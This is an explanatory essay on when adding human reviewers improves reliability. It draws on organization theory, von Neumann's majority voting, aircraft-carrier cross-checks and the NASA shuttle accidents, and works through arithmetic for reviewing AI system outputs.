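# Redundancy in organizations and when extra human reviewers reduce reliability

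## What it means to add a reviewer

Redundancy means having more people or parts able to do a job than the job strictly needs, so that one failure does not make the whole system fail. Engineers associate it with safety, although in everyday speech the word suggests waste. In *When Failure is an Option*, a study of how aviation regulators reason about reliability, Downer (2009) ranks redundancy as the most important tool for designing complex, safety-critical machines and for proving that they are reliable. A Boeing 747 has four engines but can fly relatively safely on one. Some backups run all the time, as the engines do, while others, like an emergency generator, lie idle until something breaks.

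People can serve as backups too. Airliners carry two pilots, and to fly twin-engined aircraft over wide oceans, an airline must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. Offices do the same when they ask a second person to check what someone has already checked. The political scientist Martin Landau argued in 1969 that such duplication lets an organization perform better than its members do. Scott Sagan, writing in 2004 about security at nuclear sites, argued that it can backfire.

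Their disagreement now bears on the work of AI systems, which more than one person often reviews. In software development, a colleague commonly reviews changes a programmer has made with an AI tool. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of respondents in a vendor-sponsored survey of engineers and engineering leaders called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. In legal work, several lawyers may be responsible for one filing. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three attorneys had violated rules of professional conduct over a single brief that cited authorities invented by AI. *Biometrics* (2026), an article from CaraComp, a vendor of face-comparison software, reports that the New York Police Department's procedure for facial-recognition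 searches includes a supervisor's check, which was skipped in about a third of some 26,000 searches.

For reliability, adding a reviewer means having another person judge the same output. Hiring more reviewers does not always do this. If a team doubles its staff and splits the queue, each output still gets one review, only sooner. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, draw this distinction for military planners. They use "true redundancy" for cases where identical agents do an identical task and the organization needs only the best result, as when a message must get through on at least one of several channels. They use "expanded capacity" for cases where the organization uses everything the agents produce, as when the US Army grew from five armored divisions to 16 during the Second World War. They use "mission overlap" for cases where the agents differ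 but one success is enough, as with bombers, submarines and land-based missiles in American nuclear planning. Two reviewers with the same training and checklist resemble true redundancy, while a programmer and a security specialist who read the same change are closer to mission overlap.

### Two ways for a review to go wrong

A reviewer who can only say yes or no can make two kinds of mistake. A false approval, also called an escape, is a bad output that the review process lets through. A false rejection is a good output that the process blocks. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) built a theory of organizations on these two errors in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. They wrote about investment projects, but an AI system's output is similar in that somebody has to accept or reject it with incomplete information. They used the statistical terms Type I error for rejecting a good project and Type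 II error for accepting a bad one. Those labels are easy to swap by accident because they depend on which hypothesis the tester starts from, so the plain names are safer.

Whether a false approval or a false rejection does more harm depends on the work. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a harmful false approval. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested and jailed a man for check fraud after a facial-recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed that he had not been at the bank. In his lawsuit, the man accuses the detective of relying on the match alone. False rejections are usually less noticeable. A sound piece of code is delayed another week, or a correct match is discarded and nobody learns that it was correct.

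Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them bad. One reviewer reads them all, catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones.

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Good outputs | about 902 | about 48 | 950 |

The reviewer passes ten bad outputs and rejects about 48 good ones. The share of bad outputs among those released falls from 5% to about 1.1%. More than half of the rejected outputs are good, even though the reviewer is right about good outputs 19 times in 20. Good outputs outnumber bad ones by 19 to one at the start, so even a small error rate on them produces many rejections. A second reviewer is supposed to catch some of the ten bad outputs that passed, and the organization will also want to know what happens to the 48 good ones.

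### Two rules for combining verdicts

Reviewers can disagree, so an organization that adds one also needs a way to turn several verdicts into a decision. Engineers faced the same problem with machines. Downer traces the modern use of redundancy to a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, who was trying to build a reliable computer from thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Von Neumann proposed feeding the same data into several identical machines and accepting whatever result most of them gave. In Downer's account, the advance was conceiving a system that could use duplicate parts, since duplication itself was not new.

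The two basic rules for combining human reviewers' decisions are opposite extremes. Under an all-must-approve rule, an output passes only if every reviewer approves it. Sah and Stiglitz call this arrangement a hierarchy. In their example, a lower bureau evaluates every project and forwards the ones it approves to a higher bureau, which makes the final choice, so either bureau can reject a project. Under an any-may-approve rule, an output passes if at least one reviewer approves it. They call this a polyarchy and illustrate it with two independent firms, where a project that one firm turns down can still go to the other.

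Photocopying is a case of the second kind. Sah (1991) recounts in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* that almost all the major office-equipment companies saw no attractive market in the technology when it became feasible. Xerox did, and its approval alone was enough for the idea to go ahead. The idea might have died if a single company, or a committee whose members each had a veto, had controlled the decision. In Sah's shorthand, a second reviewer gives a project a second chance in a polyarchy but adds a second hurdle in a hierarchy.

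Other rules, such as majority vote, lie between these two. Sah describes a committee of *n* members that accepts a project if at least *k* of them accept it. Setting *k* to *n* gives the all-must-approve rule, and setting it to one gives the any-may-approve rule. If every member judged perfectly, the choice of *k* would not matter, because all the votes would agree. Sah and Stiglitz likewise observe of their two systems that the arrangement of decision makers is interesting only because people err.

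When reviewers work in turn, the rule also determines which outputs the second reviewer reads. In the 1,000-output example, the second reviewer in an all-must-approve process reads the roughly 912 outputs that the first approved. Ten of them are bad, or about one in 91, compared with one in 20 for the first reviewer. In an any-may-approve process, the second reviewer instead reads the first reviewer's rejects, about 88 outputs of which 40 are bad. So one second reviewer can spend the day looking for rare errors while another, with the same job title and instructions, sees almost only doubtful cases.

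### Why "serial" and "parallel" mislead

Organization theorists and reliability engineers use "serial" and "parallel" in opposite senses when the purpose is to stop bad outputs. Sah and Stiglitz place the reviewers of a hierarchy "in series" and those of a polyarchy "in parallel", an analogy they take from relay circuits. A relay is a switch, and current flows through two switches on one wire only if both are closed, but through two switches on separate branches if either is closed. Similarly, a project passes a hierarchy only if every reviewer approves it, but passes a polyarchy if any reviewer does.

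Reliability engineers draw much the same diagrams, but they ask whether a job gets done. A series system does its job only if every component works. A parallel system fails only when all of its components fail, as USACE's *ETL 1110-2-560*, a technical letter from the US Army Corps of Engineers, defines it. For three components with reliabilities *R*₁, *R*₂ and *R*₃, the letter gives the reliability of the parallel system as

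1 − (1 − *R*₁)(1 − *R*₂)(1 − *R*₃).

Each bracket is one component's chance of failing, and their product is the chance that all three fail together.

Suppose two reviewers check each output one after the other, and either can block it. If their job is to stop bad outputs, they form a parallel system in the engineering sense, because the system fails only if both miss a bad output. This is true even though a diagram of the workflow would show them in series. If their job is to let good outputs through, the same two reviewers form a series system, because one mistaken rejection is enough to block a good output.

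| Rule | Name in organization theory | Engineering view: stopping bad outputs | Engineering view: passing good outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-must-approve | Serial review, hierarchy | Parallel: fails only if every reviewer misses the error | Series: fails if any reviewer wrongly rejects |
| Any-may-approve | Parallel review, polyarchy | Series: fails if any reviewer misses the error | Parallel: fails only if every reviewer wrongly rejects |

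The mix-up can do practical harm. A manager might learn from an engineering handbook that parallel components add reliability, then set up what organization theory calls parallel review, in which a bad output needs to fool only one person. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993), a study of NASA, extended Landau's ideas about redundancy to cover both types of error.

### Independence

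The engineer's formula multiplies the components' chances of failure, which is valid only if the components fail independently. Downer defines two elements as independent when the chance of one failing is not linked to the chance of the other failing. If two independent parts each have a one-in-10,000 chance of failing over some period, the chance of both failing is one in 100 million, and an engineer can calculate this without testing the pair.

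Aviation has shown how wrong the arithmetic of redundancy can be. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean lost all four engines within minutes because it had flown into volcanic ash that clogged them. They restarted after the aircraft glided down out of the cloud. Until then, Downer recounts, the industry had thought a quadruple failure so improbable that it taught pilots to read any sign of one as a faulty instrument. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a single cause makes several supposedly separate safeguards fail together. People can also be the common cause. After a multiple engine failure on a Lockheed L-1011, investigators found that the same maintenance staff had checked all three engines and left the same oil seals off each.

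Reviewers are independent if one missing an error makes another no more likely to miss it. Agreement between reviewers is a poor guide to independence, because most outputs are good and two competent people will both recognize that. A better test is how many of the bad outputs that got past the first reviewer are caught by the second. In the running example there are ten of these. An independent second reviewer with the same skill has an 80% chance of catching each one, the same as for any other bad output. A second reviewer who shares all of the first one's blind spots catches none of them, so the second review adds no protection. Sah's committee model assumes that all members are independent and equally able. These assumptions make the mathematics tractable, but someone has to check whether they hold for the actual reviewers.

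Review takes enough time that it matters whether an extra reviewer helps. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) explains that the team behind Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's programming tool, now aims for the least human review time that does not raise the number of incidents or of changes it has to undo. What must be true for a second or third reviewer to lower the number of bad outputs that pass?

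Under an all-must-approve rule, a new reviewer can only block work, so adding one cannot increase the ten escapes if everything else stays the same. To reduce them, the new reviewer must catch some of what the first one missed, which depends on independence and skill. Everything else must also stay roughly the same. The first reviewer must still catch 40 of the 50 after learning that a colleague will also look, and the people who run the AI system must not start sending riskier work because the review now seems stronger. In the Delaware case, three lawyers answered for a brief that local counsel said had arrived at the last minute, and its invented authorities still reached the court.

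## Landau's case for duplication and overlap

Landau's claim that an organization can perform better than its members has a counterpart in computing, where the conditions are easier to state exactly. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, John von Neumann (1952) assumed that every component of a machine had the same small probability of misfiring and asked how accurate the machine's final answer could be. In these lectures, which led to the 1956 paper on majority voting, he treated error as an essential part of a machine's operation, as important to the design as the intended logic.

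### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In the simplest case, three machines each give a wrong answer with probability η, and a further component, which von Neumann called a majority organ, passes on the winning answer. If the machines err independently, the majority is wrong with probability

3η² − 2η³.

The first term covers the three pairs of machines that could err together, and the second removes the extra counts of the case in which all three err. Machines that err 20% of the time give a wrong majority 10.4% of the time, while machines that err 1% of the time give one about 0.03% of the time. Voting therefore reduces the error rate by a much larger factor for good machines than for mediocre ones, and it increases the error rate if the machines are wrong more than half the time.

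The majority organ can also fail, so a machine whose final answer comes from a single organ cannot be more reliable than that organ. If each organ errs at least one time in six, repeated voting pushes the output towards a 50% chance of error. Von Neumann's proof for general networks required components that err less than 0.73% of the time. It also roughly tripled the number of components for every step added to the longest chain, so he judged the method impractical. He then replaced each wire with a bundle of wires and argued that, with good enough components, a large enough bundle could make the final error as small as desired.

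All of this assumes that components fail independently. Von Neumann conceded that malfunctions would depend on one another in a more realistic model, but he assumed independence to keep the problem simple. Without it, the general bound he could give for the error of a vote was the sum of the errors of the three inputs and the voting organ, so error might accumulate over a long chain of votes. Even the bundled design did not preserve independence by itself, because wires that branch from one wire always agree, so he added a stage that shuffles the wires before the next vote. Engineers later used the basic scheme under the name triple-modular redundancy, and in 1962 Lyons analyzed how much imperfect voting circuits reduce its benefit.

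### Landau's argument against lean organizations

Landau began *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) with an emergency landing. Soon after his flight took off, the pilot announced a mechanical failure, and a frightened passenger said that his luck had run out. The plane landed safely, and the pilot told Landau afterwards that something had been wrong with the rudder and that he had compensated by using other features of the aircraft. Landau concluded that luck played little part in the safe landing. An airliner is a very redundant system, which in his view makes it both reliable and adaptable.

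Public administration had traditionally taught that two government agencies doing the same thing waste money, a belief that helped to keep American public services monopolies (Bendor, 1980, *Redundancy in Public Transit*). Landau thought that managers who removed duplication to save money were acting as if they knew the best way to do a job when they did not. He wrote that the economy would be false and the control "a ritual".

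Landau reasoned that any plan becomes an experiment once someone puts it into effect, and that an experiment without a control cannot show which plan is best. He concluded that an organization should pursue several competing strategies at once and keep them separate. An organization with only the minimum number of parts has nothing to compare its results with and cannot detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* quotes this passage to criticize the Pentagon's practice of settling early on a single development program, as it did with the F-35 fighter.

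Taken literally, the claim is too strong. A city with one bridge inspector will learn of a missed crack if the bridge falls, but it has no way to find out beforehand. In the running example, a single reviewer approves ten bad outputs, and the office's records don't distinguish them from the 902 good ones. If a second reviewer catches eight of the ten, the office stops those eight and also learns how much the first reviewer misses.

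A second opinion can reveal an error without showing who made it. Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, tell a story from the Vietnam War in which Secretary of State Dean Rusk received two conflicting reports and believed the wrong one. The *New York Times* reported that Buddhists had taken over the radio station in Hue. Rusk telephoned the American consul there, who denied it, and that evening Rusk denounced the newspaper for lying. Some weeks later the consul admitted to a *Times* journalist that the report was correct. He had sensed from the call that Rusk did not want it to be true.

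### Duplication, overlap and where to put them

Landau's title names two forms of redundancy. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) defines duplication as two units performing the same function and overlap as two units sharing some functional areas. The airliner landed because of overlap, as other features of the aircraft did part of the rudder's work. In a law office, two associates who each read a whole brief duplicate each other's work. An associate who checks the argument and a librarian who checks the citations overlap if both would notice a citation to a nonexistent case.

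Landau and Chisholm praise President Franklin Roosevelt for keeping his agencies' jurisdictions overlapping and for checking official reports against unofficial ones, habits that many critics thought sloppy. They argue that public managers should pursue reliability instead of efficiency, because it makes little sense to economize in an organization before anyone knows whether it is effective. One of their examples is a Chrysler assembly line that kept no inventory of parts, so a strike idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not themselves on strike.

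They recommend redundancy only at the points where a failure would be devastating. To find those points, an organization should begin with what they call fault analysis, in which independent experts look for the ways a plan could fail and work out the consequences of each. They write that a Boeing 747 has three inertial navigation systems for this reason.

Landau and Chisholm's main evidence is a comparison of NASA's Apollo and space shuttle programs. During Apollo, the agency developed alternative designs in parallel, ran independent tests and had a unit outside the line of command review every critical decision, including launches. It cut these protections for the shuttle to control costs, and in 1986 the shuttle Challenger was lost with its crew. The comparison is suggestive, but the two programs differed in many other ways, and three Apollo astronauts died in a fire on the ground in 1967.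 An extra reviewer also improves reliability only if the objection reaches someone who must act on it. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the booster contractor, saw the danger and demanded a postponement on the eve of the Challenger launch, but Landau and Chisholm report that the official with the final decision never heard of it.

### The arithmetic for reviewers

The running example shows why the theory is attractive. With *n* independent reviewers who each miss 20% of the 50 bad outputs and must all approve, the expected number of false approvals is

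50 × 0.2ⁿ.

For every 1,000 outputs, one reviewer lets through 10 bad ones, two reviewers let through 2, and three let through an average of 0.4. The office pays for three times as many reviews as with one reviewer, and 1/25 as many bad outputs get through. If the three reviewers decided by majority, they would let through 5.2, because two mistaken approvals would be enough to pass a bad output.

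These numbers hold only if the reviewers miss errors independently. The reviewers must also be equally good at catching errors, even though bad outputs become rarer at each stage. When they work in sequence, the third reviewer looks for two bad outputs among roughly 860. Adding reviewers must not change how hard each one works or the quality of the AI system's work, and no reviewer may abuse the access that comes with the job.

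The reviewers must also be able to judge the same outputs. If the second reviewer is a specialist who can judge only 40 of the 50 bad outputs and must approve the rest, then on average 1.6 of those 40 escape, along with two of the ten that only the first reviewer can judge. Overlap therefore lets through an average of 3.6 bad outputs, compared with two under full duplication, although a specialist may be worth using to catch errors that another generalist would miss.

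Finally, rejected outputs must stay rejected. Von Neumann's point about the last component applies to offices as well as computers. If a clerical slip or an impatient manager releases 1% of the outputs that three reviewers have rejected, that lets out about 0.5 bad outputs, more than the 0.4 that all three reviewers missed. A better release procedure would therefore help more than a fourth reviewer.

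The calculation leaves out false rejections, which Heimann's study of NASA later brought into Landau's theory.

### Federalism and public transit

In 1973 Landau extended his argument to American federalism. National and state governments have their own legislatures, courts and agencies, often with authority over the same matters, so one level may act where the other fails. Landau was interpreting a constitution, which cannot show that the political system has lasted because of its redundancy. His argument also covers two different arrangements. Overlapping powers let either government act, whereas both houses of Congress must pass a bill before it can become law.

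Bendor tested the theory more directly in a report that he later developed into a 1985 book, *Parallel Systems*. The report came from within Landau's circle, as part of a transit research series that also included Landau, Chisholm and Webber's *Redundancy in Public Transit Vol. I* (1980). Bendor expected overlapping transit services to be more reliable when something went wrong, and competing planners to search harder for alternatives. He compared separate bus and rail agencies in the San Francisco Bay Area with a single agency in Washington, D.C., and examined competition between planning bodies in Minneapolis–St. Paul.

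In the Bay Area, the bus and train services together were more reliable than either alone. Two long strikes stopped the buses, while mechanical faults and labor disputes disrupted the trains. The agencies were almost completely independent, so a failure in one did not impair the other. Washington fit the theory less well. Its single agency ran more reliably than Bendor had expected, largely because its technical design was conservative, though managers neglected the old, deteriorating bus system. The case suggests that a reliable component can make up for the lack of a second one, at least for a while.

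Access Magazine's *Redundancy the Lesson from the Loma Prieta Earthquake* argues that the most important lesson of the 1989 earthquake was the value of the Bay Area's many routes. While the Bay Bridge was out of use, motorists took other bridges and many commuters switched to the rail tube under the bay. The tube had a great deal of unused capacity, which an efficiency expert might have counted as waste before the earthquake.

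The transit cases support the central idea that two fallible services can outperform either one, provided that separate causes disrupt them. But they compare very few cities, and the cities differ in more than their degree of redundancy. An additional reviewer can also stop good work, and the transit studies include no equivalent, since a train does not prevent a bus from running.

### Cross-checks on aircraft carriers

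The closest observations of people checking one another come from the US Navy. In 1984 the political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin, all at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that do hazardous work every day and have few accidents, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. These became known as high-reliability organizations. The researchers followed two aircraft carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, through training and across the Pacific. Carriers seemed unlikely to be reliable, since the crews were young and about half the officers left each year.

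Rochlin and colleagues give the example of the arresting gear on an aircraft carrier, the cables that stop a landing plane. For each landing, the crew must set four engines to suit the plane's speed and weight. If a setting is too heavy, the cable can tear out the tailhook, and if it is too light, the plane can roll off the end of the deck. Separate teams in different compartments set the engines by hand. Personnel in two other places repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people may be listening. The researchers noticed that experienced listeners hardly follow the conversation but react almost instantly to any departure from the routine.

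By April 1987 the *Enterprise* had made 250,000 arrested landings, involving about a million settings, and no recorded setting error had cost an aircraft. Experienced crew members guessed that six or seven serious errors had occurred across the whole fleet in twenty years. From this the researchers estimated that an uncorrected setting error with serious consequences happens about once in a million settings.

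Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations in the right circumstances. In effect, this was an all-must-approve rule with many reviewers. Superiors might criticize a sailor's decision later, but the Navy did not punish sailors for being wrong, so that they would use their veto.

Ships have little room for spare crew, so Rochlin and colleagues looked for kinds of backup that needed fewer extra people, citing Allan Lerner's 1986 article *There Is More Than One Way to Be Redundant*. In what they call "stressing the survivor", units normally work below capacity so that they can take on the tasks of one that fails. The unused space in the Bay Area's rail tube served the same purpose. Another method is to mobilize reserves, people with other main jobs who have learned enough to step in. Most carrier officers could do several jobs besides their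 own. Both methods help an office whose reviewer is ill or overloaded, but catching an error that a working reviewer has overlooked takes a cross-check like the one on the arresting gear.

The carrier study shows that people can sustain dense mutual checking in a dangerous workplace, but not how much that checking contributed to the safety record. The researchers chose organizations that already had few accidents, and they had no equally hazardous organizations with less redundancy for comparison. Crews did not record incorrect settings that someone fixed in time, so nobody knows whether the listeners caught thousands of mistakes or hardly any. In the running example, we would know how many bad outputs got through but not how many the second reviewer stopped.

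Constant training may also explain much of the record. Flight Safety Australia reports that the Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, but Rochlin and colleagues note that carriers also gained angled decks, better landing lights and air traffic control radar after 1946. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original research examined subunits, such as flight operations, which did not necessarily represent the whole organization.

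### The same arithmetic for people and AI

A recent argument about AI safety tests relies on the same multiplication. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to a benchmark whose creators judged AI models unsafe for laboratory work because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that the model would be working alongside a person. If the researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%, both miss the same hazard

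0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06,

or 6% of the time. With a tired researcher on a night shift who misses half the hazards, the joint figure is 15%, still far better than the researcher alone. Here the AI checks the human, but the formula is the same when a human checks the AI.

The 6% is a projection. The two miss rates alone are compatible with any joint rate from zero, if the AI catches everything the researcher misses, to 20%, if it catches none of it. Radpour expects the errors to be largely uncorrelated when the AI acts as an auditor, because a model does not tire or develop tunnel vision. That is plausible for lapses of attention, but less so for a hazard missing from the written experimental plan, since the person and the model may both be relying on the plan.

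The researcher also has to act on the warning, as Radpour acknowledges. If people heed only half of the AI's correct warnings, the joint miss rate rises from 6% to 13%, even if people and AI miss errors independently. In a clinical study that Radpour cites, diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% when clinicians had AI support, a 45% reduction compared with the 70% implied by the laboratory projection. Because the tasks differ, the gap can't be used to estimate how many errors people and AI share. But the measured figure is better evidence of what a second checker adds than a figure calculated by multiplying two separate miss rates.

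## Structure decides which errors extra reviewers prevent

The case for a second reviewer depends on false rejections as well as false approvals. In the running example, adding a second reviewer under an all-must-approve rule cuts false approvals from 10 to 2 but raises false rejections from about 48 to about 93. Under an any-may-approve rule, it raises false approvals to 18 and cuts false rejections to about 2. This suggests that the rule for combining verdicts matters more than the number of reviewers, since a rule that stops more bad work tends to stop more good work too.

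### How hierarchies and polyarchies err

In 1985, Sah and Stiglitz set out the simplest version of the argument in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*. In their model, an organization chooses among many projects, of which a fraction α are good. A good project earns *x*₁ and a bad one loses *x*₂. Each reviewer approves a good project with probability *p*₁ and a bad one with a smaller probability *p*₂, and reviewers tell one another only yes or no.

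If two independent reviewers each approve a project with probability *p*, a hierarchy accepts it with probability

*p*²,

and a polyarchy accepts it with probability

*p* + (1 − *p*)*p* = *p*(2 − *p*).

In a polyarchy, the probability of approval is the chance that the first reviewer approves plus the chance that the first rejects and the second approves. This is always higher than in a hierarchy unless reviewers never err, so a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

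The two systems give different answers only when the reviewers disagree. A polyarchy accepts every project with a split verdict and a hierarchy rejects every one. A polyarchy therefore does better if

α*x*₁*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) > (1 − α)*x*₂*p*₂(1 − *p*₂),

which means that the projects with split verdicts are, on average, worth accepting. In the running example, where *p*₁ is 0.95 and *p*₂ is 0.2, two reviewers disagree about roughly 106 outputs, of which 90 are good and 16 are bad. Releasing them all is the better policy unless a false approval costs more than 5.6 times as much as a false rejection.

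The better structure also depends on how lenient the reviewers are. If the total value at stake in good projects equals the total at stake in bad ones, a hierarchy does better when reviewers are more likely to approve a bad project than to reject a good one. The reviewer in the running example is lenient in this sense. When reviewers are strict and already reject many good projects, adding a colleague who can overrule a rejection helps more.

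In their earlier paper on economic systems, Sah and Stiglitz judged the conditions favoring polyarchy to be more plausible. They were comparing whole economies, in which a bad investment usually loses a limited sum. Their judgment does not apply to an office checking drug doses, where one false approval may do more harm than hundreds of delays.

### The running example under different rules

The table compares several review arrangements for the same 1,000 outputs, on the assumption that reviewers err independently. In the majority arrangement, the third reviewer reads only the outputs on which the first two disagree.

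| Arrangement | False approvals | False rejections | Reviews carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10 | about 48 | 1,000 |
| Two, all must approve | 2 | about 93 | about 1,912 |
| Two, any may approve | 18 | about 2 | about 1,088 |
| Three, majority decides | about 5 | about 7 | about 2,106 |
| Three, all must approve | 0.4 | about 135 | about 2,772 |
| Five, four must approve | 0.3 | about 21 | up to 5,000 |

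A majority of three reviewers makes fewer errors of both kinds than one reviewer does, so not every arrangement trades one error for the other. The trade-off does hold when the number of reviewers is fixed. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, show that requiring one more approval from a committee of a given size always makes it less likely to accept a project, whether good or bad. But an organization that adds reviewers can also change the number of approvals it requires, and the right combination reduces both errors. For example, requiring four approvals from five reviewers leads to fewer errors of both kinds than requiring three reviewers to all approve, though it takes much more reading.

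A large enough committee can make both errors arbitrarily rare, provided that the required share of approvals stays between *p*₂ and *p*₁, which are 20% and 95% in the running example. Unanimity requires 100%, so a growing committee eventually blocks nearly everything. Fourteen reviewers with a veto each would reject more than half of the good outputs.

Organizations can also combine the two basic forms. In their 1985 paper, Sah and Stiglitz consider a polyarchy made up of *m* hierarchies with *n* levels each, which accepts a project with probability

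1 − (1 − *p*ⁿ)ᵐ.

An office could build a small version with two pairs of reviewers. An output is released if both members of the first pair approve it. Otherwise it goes to the second pair, who can release it if they both approve. This appeal system would make about four false approvals and nine false rejections, and would require about 2,150 reviews. It works only if the second pair judge the output afresh instead of deferring to the rejection.

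### Bad outputs, costs and the best rule

Sah and Stiglitz derive the best number of approvals to require from a committee of a given size. Their condition is easiest to understand in terms of odds. In the running example, the odds that an output is good are 19 to one before review. A reviewer approves 95% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, so each approval multiplies the odds by 4.75. A reviewer rejects 5% of good outputs and 80% of bad ones, so each rejection divides the odds by 16. If a false approval is k times as bad as a false rejection, the organization should release the output when the final odds are higher than k to one.

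With three reviewers, an output that gets two approvals and one rejection has odds of

19 × 4.75² ÷ 16 ≈ 26.8.

Majority rule releases this output and unanimity blocks it. Unanimity is therefore the better rule only if a false approval costs at least 27 times as much as a false rejection. The same calculation for one approval and two rejections shows when any-may-approve beats majority rule. Both thresholds depend heavily on how many outputs are bad to begin with:

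| Share of outputs that are bad | Any-may-approve is best if a false approval costs less than | All-must-approve is best if a false approval costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 false rejections | 140 false rejections |
| 5% | 0.35 | 27 |
| 20% | 0.07 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 1.4 |

Between the two thresholds, majority rule is best. Suppose a false approval does ten times as much harm as a false rejection. An office with three reviewers should then use majority rule if 5% of the outputs are bad, but require unanimity if 20% are. If the AI system improves and the share falls to 1%, unanimity becomes much harder to justify, unless the remaining errors are more harmful. An office that chose its rule when the system was new may therefore be using the wrong one a year later.

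Sah and Stiglitz find that when reviewers are equally prone to both errors, the best rule moves closer to a simple majority as the reviewers improve or the committee grows. It becomes stricter if it started below a majority and looser if it started above one.

### How many reviews are worth paying for

Since enough reviewers could in principle eliminate errors, Sah and Stiglitz argue that organizations remain fallible because reviewing is expensive. Suppose that one review costs a tenth as much as a false rejection. Under an all-must-approve rule, each new reviewer in the running example then adds the following:

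| Reviewer | Outputs read | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs blocked | Worth adding if a false approval costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 40 | about 48 | 3.7 false rejections |
| Second | about 912 | 8 | about 45 | 17 |
| Third | about 859 | 1.6 | about 43 | 81 |

Each reviewer catches a fifth as many bad outputs as the one before, while reading nearly as much and blocking nearly as many good outputs. Under an any-may-approve rule, a second reviewer reads only the 88 rejected outputs, rescuing 45 good ones and releasing eight bad ones. Adding this reviewer is worthwhile if a false approval is less than about 4.5 times as bad as a false rejection. If it is between 4.5 and 14.5 times as bad, a single reviewer does better overall than any of the larger arrangements in the earlier table, even though every reviewer is independent and works hard.

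Sah and Stiglitz conclude from such calculations that when reviews are more expensive, a committee should have fewer members and require fewer approvals, with the number of members falling by more than the number of approvals. They also find that when the supply of projects is better, the best number of levels in a hierarchy falls, because the upper levels have fewer bad projects to catch, but the best number of units in a polyarchy rises.

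A hierarchy costs less than a committee in which everyone reads everything, though the saving is small in the running example because reviewers approve most outputs. But a hierarchy takes longer to accept an output, since the output must wait in several queues. The model's main results exclude the cost of this delay.

### NASA and the two errors

Heimann applied this two-error version of Landau's theory to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. For a space agency, launching an unsafe shuttle is a false approval and postponing a safe launch is a false rejection. Landau and Chisholm had blamed the accident partly on the removal of independent checks that NASA had used during Apollo. In the two-error theory, those checks could also cause false rejections by delaying safe launches.

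In *Acceptable Risks*, a 1997 book comparing NASA with the Food and Drug Administration's handling of AIDS treatments, Heimann describes agencies whose political superiors tell them not to obstruct new technology but also expect them to prevent every major accident. No single change in the approval rule can satisfy both demands.

The argument on the night before the Challenger launch shows how a rule can change without anyone rewriting it. Morton Thiokol's engineers feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the joints of its booster rockets would fail, and the company officially recommended the delay they wanted. The launch had already been delayed five times. According to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, NASA officials objected that the engineers could not prove the seals would fail. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that this reversed the normal practice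 of requiring engineers to show that a launch was safe. Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made* quotes this testimony and recounts that Thiokol's managers withdrew their recommendation after a private discussion.

On paper, the contractor could say no, and at first it did. But a reviewer who must prove that something will go wrong before a rejection counts has much less power than one who can simply withhold approval. The running example gives a sense of the difference. If two reviewers with a veto each give up half of their correct rejections under pressure, each one now misses 60% of bad outputs, and together they let through

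50 × 0.6² = 18,

as many as under an any-may-approve rule.

Heimann compared NASA's behavior before and after the accident. NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years and set up a safety office at headquarters, outside the shuttle program's chain of command. These changes made a false approval less likely and a false rejection more likely. They did not prevent the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. In *Repeated Failures in the Management of High Risk Technologies*, Heimann (2005) uses both accidents to illustrate how political and organizational factors can trap an organization in "cycles of failure".

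The two-error theory suggests how such a cycle could arise. After a disaster, an agency adds people who can say no. Everyone sees the delays these people cause but not the accidents they prevent, so pressure builds to weaken the checks until another disaster occurs. In *The Perfect is the Enemy of the Best*, Bendor and Kumar (2005) use drug approval as an example to examine when an agency that adjusts its policy by experience would reach the right balance between the two errors.

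The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) instead emphasized the "normalization of deviance", after comparing the histories of decisions behind the two accidents. The term, from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how people come to accept a departure from the design once it has repeatedly done no harm. NASA had kept flying even though insulating foam may have broken off the shuttle's fuel tank on every mission. Foam had come off the same part of the tank as in the Columbia accident on 10% of the flights for which there was visible evidence.

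This reading seriously challenges a purely structural one. In Sah and Stiglitz's formulas, a reviewer's chance of approving a bad project is fixed, but at NASA that chance seems to have risen as people got used to the problem. If every office comes to regard falling foam as routine, giving another office a veto will not stop the launch. NASA lost Columbia after adding a safety office, which suggests that formal approval powers were at most part of the explanation, though two accidents at one agency cannot show how large a part.

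### When everyone must agree

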